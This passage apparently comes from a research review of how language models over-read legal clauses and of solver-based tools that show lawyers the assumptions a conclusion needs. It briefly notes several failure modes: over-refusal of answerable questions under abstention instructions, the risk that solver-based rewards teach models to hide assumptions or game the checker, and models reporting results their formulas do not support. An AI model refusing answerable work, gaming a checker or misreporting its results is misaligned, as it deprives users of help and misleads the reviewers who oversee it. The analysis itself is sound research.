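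The researchers then changed the reward. They gave four small models credit for a correct answer or a correct abstention, and penalized reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything essential was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the models still answered complete questions well. This shows that rewards can change the behavior, but not that the original rewards caused it. About 60% of the new training questions were unanswerable and came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the models may partly have learned to expect missing information.

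### What the instructions ask for

A model that goes beyond the text may be doing what the user wanted. Someone who asks "Can I repeat these prices?" probably wants practical advice, which may depend on assumptions a lawyer would make. If this were the only reason models go beyond the text, telling them to read strictly would stop it.

All five models in Wang and colleagues' contract experiment over-entailed even under the simple prompt, which told them to read strictly. The experiment doesn't show how much that instruction reduced the problem, because it didn't test a prompt that asked for an ordinary legal reading. Over-entailment increased under the structured prompt, but that prompt changed several things at once, so the increase can't be attributed to its request for assumptions alone.

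McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true. Its rate of false "entailed" answers fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for hypotheses it considered true and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the others. The instruction made the model slightly more cautious but hardly changed its reliance on memory.

Instructions have a much larger effect when they explicitly allow the model to decline to answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of small open models on factual questions, using the scoring rule from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate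 by only 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule should usually have abstained more.

Poor self-knowledge could not fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it, and they still barely responded to the threshold. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Moon reports that the four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but scored worse than a system that always abstains at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

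Telling a model to defer can also make it too cautious, as happened with GPT 5.2 on the unemployment claims. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found the same side effect on a smaller scale. In its 50-question test, an instruction to abstain eliminated GPT-4o's unsupported answers but also led it to refuse 10% of the questions it could have answered. A higher abstention rate therefore does not by itself show that a model is checking the text more carefully.

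Training data may also teach models to go beyond the text. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that some inference datasets define entailment by what people would infer, which it calls "entailment by democracy". A model trained on such labels may have learned a different meaning of "entailed" from the one used in a strict prompt. The paper raises this possibility but does not measure it.

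### Telling the causes apart

The explanations often predict the same answer. A model might answer that the clause covers spoken prices because lawyers write that way, because most agreements cover speech, because it has learned to avoid "neutral", or because it reads "entailed" loosely. *Thomson* describes a general test with the same ambiguity. A document gives the number of solo drivers in 2009 but the number of carpoolers only for 2015, so when the model is asked which group was larger in 2009, the correct answer is "unknown". A model that answers "solo drivers" could be remembering or guessing.

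The direction of the errors gives some help. A habit of answering should produce unsupported contradictions as well as unsupported entailments. With the simple prompt, Wang and colleagues found both, but not equally:

| Model | Neutral labeled as entailed | Neutral labeled as contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 7.8% |
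| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 4.9% |

The errors favored entailment by a factor of about two to six, and a habit of answering does not explain this by itself. Familiarity might explain it, because the hypotheses describe common terms of confidentiality agreements, and so might topical overlap between the clause and the hypothesis. However, models do not favor "yes" on every legal task, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied most of the incomplete unemployment claims.

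A better experiment would vary familiarity and instructions separately. The confidentiality clause does not establish that the recipient must return documents on request, which is a common term, or that it must pay a fixed sum for each breach, which is probably less common. Researchers could test many such pairs under a strict instruction and under a request for an ordinary legal reading:

- If memory of typical contracts is the main cause, models should accept the common terms more often, even under the strict instruction.
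- If models are mainly following the request, most of the errors should disappear under the strict instruction.
- If they have a habit of answering, errors should remain for both kinds of term and include unsupported contradictions.

Prompts alone cannot show whether a model is imitating legal writing or recalling typical contracts, because both behaviors come from the same documents. Telling the two apart would require changing the training text, which outside researchers cannot do with the leading commercial models.

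## Methods for showing a reviewer the missing assumption

A lawyer reviewing a model's answer needs to know which proposition is missing and where to look for it, but not why the model went beyond the text. A "neutral" label doesn't identify the missing proposition or where to look for it. Wang and Gilpin propose software that finds the proposition and presents it to the lawyer as a question. They have published no results for this proposal, but other researchers have built and tested some of the parts it would need.

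### From a neutral label to a question

Let P be the clause, H the hypothesis and K a pool of candidate assumptions. The software looks for the smallest set A, chosen from K, that meets two conditions:

- P ∧ A is satisfiable, so the assumptions are consistent with the clause.
- P ∧ A ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, so the clause and the assumptions together entail H.

The first condition excludes assumptions that contradict the clause, which would otherwise qualify because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. To find assumptions that would make the clause contradict H, the software replaces ¬H with H in the second condition.

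Take the limited-use clause, which does not by itself confine the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement. The software could ask the lawyer:

> This conclusion follows only if the agreement states every purpose for which the supplier discloses confidential information. Does another clause, the context of the deal or general contract law establish that?

The lawyer would probably look for a definition of "Purpose" or an opening description of the deal. If one of them settles the point, the memo can cite it alongside the clause. If neither does, the lawyer's "no" rules out only one route to the conclusion, though Wang and Gilpin treat it as confirmation that the contract leaves the question open. Another clause might forbid the same uses for a different reason, so the software should offer the next-smallest set before stopping.

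It should also include the opposite question of whether the supplier disclosed anything for a purpose the agreement doesn't state, and whether the recipient may use it for that purpose. If both answers are yes, the hypothesis is false. A lawyer who sees only the first question may accept the assumption just because it is already written out.

The solver can help with the second question without extra work, because it assigns a neutral label by finding a situation like the price list disclosed for a joint venture. Many lawyers would find that situation easier to judge than a general rule. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* describes a similar technique, in which a solver finds a situation where two translations of a text differ and a language model uses that situation to choose between them.

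### Why the smallest assumption can be useless

If the pool of candidate assumptions has no limits, "if P then H" always works. Together with P it entails H, and it is consistent with P whenever the label is neutral. It is also the weakest assumption that works, since every other successful assumption implies it. But showing it to a lawyer amounts to asking whether the clause, if in force, establishes the hypothesis, which is the original question.

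Banning that formula isn't enough. In the earlier encoding (C for confidential, D for disclosed, S for stated, F for forbidden), each of these assumptions is consistent with the clause and makes the hypothesis follow:

| Assumption | Formula |
|---|---|
| No information is confidential. | ∀x ¬C(x) |
| The agreement states every possible purpose. | ∀p S(p) |
| The agreement forbids every use of any information. | ∀x ∀p F(x, p) |
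| The agreement states every purpose of disclosure. | ∀x ∀p [(C(x) ∧ D(x, p)) → S(p)] |

Of the four candidate assumptions, only the last is worth a lawyer's time, and it is the longest. A search for the fewest formulas would rank all four equally, and a search for the fewest symbols would select an absurd assumption.

Researchers who study missing premises outside law have restricted the candidates in different ways. In prompts reproduced in *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of this kind of reasoning, the model must supply a single missing fact and may not answer with a rule. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar prompt but accepts a fact that either proves or disproves the query. A ban on rules excludes "if P then H", but it also excludes the assumption about purposes of disclosure, which is a rule.

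Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, allow rules of a fixed shape. Their system, ARGOS, starts from one or two facts that the premises already establish, and a language model suggests what follows from them. From "the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter", for example, it might suggest that the fox reflects sunlight. The model scores each suggestion for common sense and relevance, and the system adds the first one that scores above 0.3 on both. On logic problems with some background information removed, ARGOS consistently did better than existing methods.

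The scoring would be hard to transfer to law. ARGOS counts a statement as common sense if a language model rates it as true without any context. Convolve's belief that both sides had understood their spoken disclosures to be confidential might well pass that test, but Convolve lost the case. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) defines the task as finding the answer most people would accept, which has the same weakness. Cotnareanu and colleagues show that the answer doesn't depend on which commonsense statements the system adds, as long as common sense never contradicts the premises. Opposing lawyers, however, regularly propose assumptions that are each consistent with the clause but not with each other.

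A pool of candidate assumptions for legal reasoning would need to contain things that somebody has authority to settle, such as definitions, default rules, trade practices and facts about the deal. But the smallest set that completes the argument may not be the one a lawyer would use. In *Wood*, the shortest addition was the promise to make reasonable efforts, which was the very point in dispute. Cardozo's argument relied on the exclusive right, the payment out of profits and a rule about when courts imply terms. This list is longer, but the other side can challenge each item specifically.

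For the same reason, the number of assumptions is a doubtful guide to how hard a question is. Wang and Gilpin suggest that the software can classify an example with confidence when it needs only a few simple assumptions, and that needing many or complex ones indicates a hard question of interpretation. But Convolve needed only one simple assumption, and it litigated that assumption as far as a federal appeals court.

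### Deleting claims instead of adding assumptions

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) solves the reverse problem of finding statements to remove, rather than a missing assumption to add. It splits a model's answer into separate claims, translates them into logic and compares them with the source. If they conflict, it searches for a *minimal correction subset*, a set of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no statement removed unnecessarily.

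Suppose a model answers that the recipient may use the price list for any purpose and must return it on request. The limited-use clause contradicts the first claim, so the correction subset contains that claim, and VERGE prompts the model to revise it. The clause neither contradicts nor supports the second claim.

VERGE labels a claim "possible" if it is neither entailed nor contradicted. A possible claim gets 0.7 points, an entailed claim 1 and a contradicted claim 0. VERGE accepts an answer if its claims are consistent with each other and its overall score is at least 0.75. By the published formula, an answer with four entailed claims and one possible claim scores about 0.8, so VERGE can accept an answer that contains an unsupported conclusion. Its feedback to the model doesn't include the assumption that would support that conclusion.

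The same mathematics could still help a reviewer, with one calculation listing what a lawyer must prove and another listing what an opponent must attack. Suppose the spoken prices would fall within the clause if either a definition covered speech or a trade practice treated quotations as secret. The customer's lawyer has to establish only one of these assumptions to reach the conclusion, but an opponent has to defeat both to leave it open. The two assumptions together form the minimal correction subset of the candidates.

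Singh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.7% with the deletion step and 83.0% without it on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. These puzzles state all their rules, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a contract. VERGE also has a language model write "bridging axioms" that connect vague words to precise ones, for example by treating "small" as less than ten. In a contract, an axiom like that could be the assumption a lawyer should see.

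### A system that writes the missing premises

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing system to Wang and Gilpin's proposal. The system translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic, and the Z3 solver checks whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model proposes premises from the source or from common sense. The system discards any that contradict the earlier steps, combines the rest and checks again. A reviewer can then read the list of premises.

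Feng and colleagues tested the method on tax questions from SARA, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only 15.2% of the reasoning passed, compared with 0.6% for a version that didn't generate premises. Among the answers whose reasoning passed, 87.0% were correct, compared with 80.0% of all answers.

The system kept every consistent candidate, so the premises were not minimal. A language model judge rated 83.9% of the commonsense premises acceptable and 77.0% necessary. Lawyers need to check those ratings, because in a small study of human rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that model judges agreed with each other far more than with trained annotators.

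The paper's main worked example also shows how VeriCoT can leave an assumption unlisted. In the example, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits, and VeriCoT checks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, qualifies in 2023. It correctly adds a premise connecting age to year of birth. But its formula for living with someone has no date, so it treats Charlie as living with Bob in 2023 without listing that as a premise. The solver can't detect this gap because the translation can't express when Charlie lived with Bob.

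### Translating the formula back into English

If the translation is wrong, the software may ask the lawyer the wrong question or none at all. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test translations without needing a correct one for comparison:

1. A model translates a legal rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into English.
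3. In another call, it translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

If the two formulas aren't equivalent, a model identifies the first step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones and checks again, up to three times. The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas, and compared it with starting again from the original rule. The table shows how often the two formulas ended up equivalent.

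| Rules | Model | No repair | Starting again | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Targeted repair clearly beat starting again only for Claude on the traffic rules. Its small lead on the wildlife rules disappeared in a repeat of the experiment. GPT-5.2 nearly always picked the first step as the faulty one. When Claude chose which step to repair, GPT-5.2's results rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

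These percentages measure agreement between two formulas, and both can be wrong. To see whether agreement indicates a good translation, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's translations without seeing the solver's result. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, three had minor errors and eight were faithful, so most of the failures were false alarms. Errors were more common among the failures, as expected, but chance alone would put at least three of the four flawed translations there about 21% of the time. A larger automatic comparison of the original and back-translated English found 1.4 to 2.5 times as many serious mismatches among rules that failed as among those that passed, although Amrollahi and colleagues consider that measure noisy.

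The method can't catch an error in the first translation that the later translations preserve. Suppose the model translates the limited-use clause as forbidding any use that the agreement doesn't state, which adds the missing assumption without listing it. The back-translation will describe the altered rule accurately, and the second formula will match the first. The check will pass, the solver will return "entailed", and the lawyer won't get a question about the assumption. Amrollahi and colleagues give the similar case of a condition that the first translation drops. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that round trips are not always a reliable test of the original translation.

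A lawyer could catch this error by comparing the clause with its back-translation, since both are in English. That would be a good use of the method, though the study didn't test it. The lawyer would still need the rest of the document, because the system translates each rule separately and can miss a definition or exception in another section. Exceptions within a rule also caused errors. In some of the 26 rules that no method repaired, the back-translation turned an exception into a positive statement, and the second formula reversed its meaning.

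### Insurance policies with an expert's vocabulary

Another approach is to have an expert settle some of the assumptions before the model starts. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, asked models whether a simplified hospital insurance policy covered nine claims. In one claim, an off-duty police officer went to hospital after his son bit him on the ankle. The policy excludes injuries arising from police service, but this injury did not arise from it. Most of the models got this claim wrong when they answered directly.

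The researchers then had the models translate the policy and the claims into Prolog. In a final version, an expert gave the models a list of facts every claim would contain, such as the reason for going to hospital.

| Model | Direct answer | Prolog without guidance | Prolog with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| OpenAI o1 (preview version in the first two tests) | 88% | 89% | 100% |

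Logic alone therefore made two of the three models worse. The guidance helped, but the task in the last column was also easier, because the researchers supplied the nine claims already written in Prolog. On two more complicated fertility coverages from a real student health plan, o1's guided programs scored 95% and 87%, while GPT-4o's scored 56% and 37%. One of GPT-4o's programs omitted a rule that women aged 39 or over need a hormone test from the previous six months. The program can run without that rule, and a reviewer could not detect the omission from its answer.

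All these models are old, and the test was small. An expert also has to prepare the vocabulary for each policy, a fixed cost that an insurer could spread over thousands of claims but a company signing a single confidentiality agreement could not.

### Training on the solver's result

Wang and Gilpin also propose using a solver to train models by rewarding conclusions that the source formally supports. Kant and colleagues suggest something similar with a Prolog interpreter. None of these ideas has been tested on legal text, but Feng and colleagues have trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on VeriCoT's results for biomedical questions and logic puzzles.

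The researchers first trained the model on reasoning that had passed the check. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on a random selection of reasoning gave 47.3%. On the biomedical questions, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 79.7%, compared with 78.5% for the random selection. They then trained the model to prefer reasoning that passed over reasoning that failed. This raised the pass rate by about four percentage points on both tasks, but accuracy barely changed.

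The second result could mean that the model learned to support the same answers better, which would be valuable in law, or that it learned to write reasoning that suits the checker. Rewarding a model whenever Z3 returns "entailed" gives it an incentive to put the missing assumption into its translation of the clause. Unless something else checks the translation, the reward would encourage the error it was meant to prevent. A model could also earn the reward by making only trivial claims, so the training would have to reward useful answers too.

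Feedback about whether a formula runs is not enough either. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), letting models revise their translations repeatedly increased the number that compiled but not the number that were correct.

### Asking the model to list its assumptions

A much easier method is to add a sentence to the prompt: "List every assumption your conclusion needs that the contract does not state." The lawyer gets the list in plain English, with no translation into logic. The closest test in law is the structured prompt in Wang and colleagues' contract experiment, but the models returned only a label, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lawyer would benefit from reading the list.

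A list of assumptions may also be incomplete, or the model may not have used it to reach its answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* points out that the commercial model it tested did much of its reasoning out of the user's sight. An assumption can still be useful to a reviewer if the conclusion needs it, even if the model never relied on it.

A solver or a second model could check whether the clause and the listed assumptions entail the conclusion, then remove each assumption in turn to see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, that assumption is unnecessary. Combining a prompt for assumptions with this check would give the lawyer a short list without requiring a search through an unlimited pool, though translation errors would remain a problem.

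Software developers face a similar problem when a model fills gaps in their instructions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) extracts the decisions a model made without being asked and links each one to the code it affects. Its evaluation separately tests whether the tool finds the decisions, locates them and helps people revise the code. A legal tool would need the same separate tests, because a correct list of assumptions is of little use to a lawyer who can't tell which sentence in the memo depends on each one.

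### Review time and undue trust

No published study appears to have tested this kind of tool with lawyers, so any claim about time saved is a guess. A well-chosen question should be quicker to answer than an open-ended instruction to check the memo. It would also identify what is missing, which the trained scorer for stated grounds does not.

The VeriCoT results suggest roughly what would happen if a reviewer skipped answers that passed a formal check. Of 100 tax answers, about 15 would pass, and two of those would be wrong. If the reviewer skipped 15 answers at random, about three would be wrong. The check would therefore prevent roughly one missed error and leave 85 answers to review as usual. Newer models may do better, but on these figures the list of premises is more useful to the reviewer than the pass result.

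Formal output could also make reviewers less careful. Singh and colleagues warn of "verified hallucinations", in which a solver proves a mistranslated claim and the user sees only that it passed. A lawyer who can't read the formulas can't notice the mistranslation. Models in the contract experiment also often reported results that their own formulas didn't support. The danger is greatest for assumptions hidden in the translation, because the software won't flag them and the lawyer may conclude that there are none.

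An experiment could measure both effects by having lawyers review the same conclusions with a solver's questions, with a model's own list of assumptions, or with the contract alone. Some of the translations would contain a planted assumption. If the lawyers with the solver's questions finished sooner but missed more of the planted assumptions, the tool would be saving time by discouraging them from reading the contract. Labeling a conclusion "follows if the agreement states every purpose of disclosure" might reduce that risk by showing the lawyer what remains to be checked, whereas "formally verified" suggests that nothing does.
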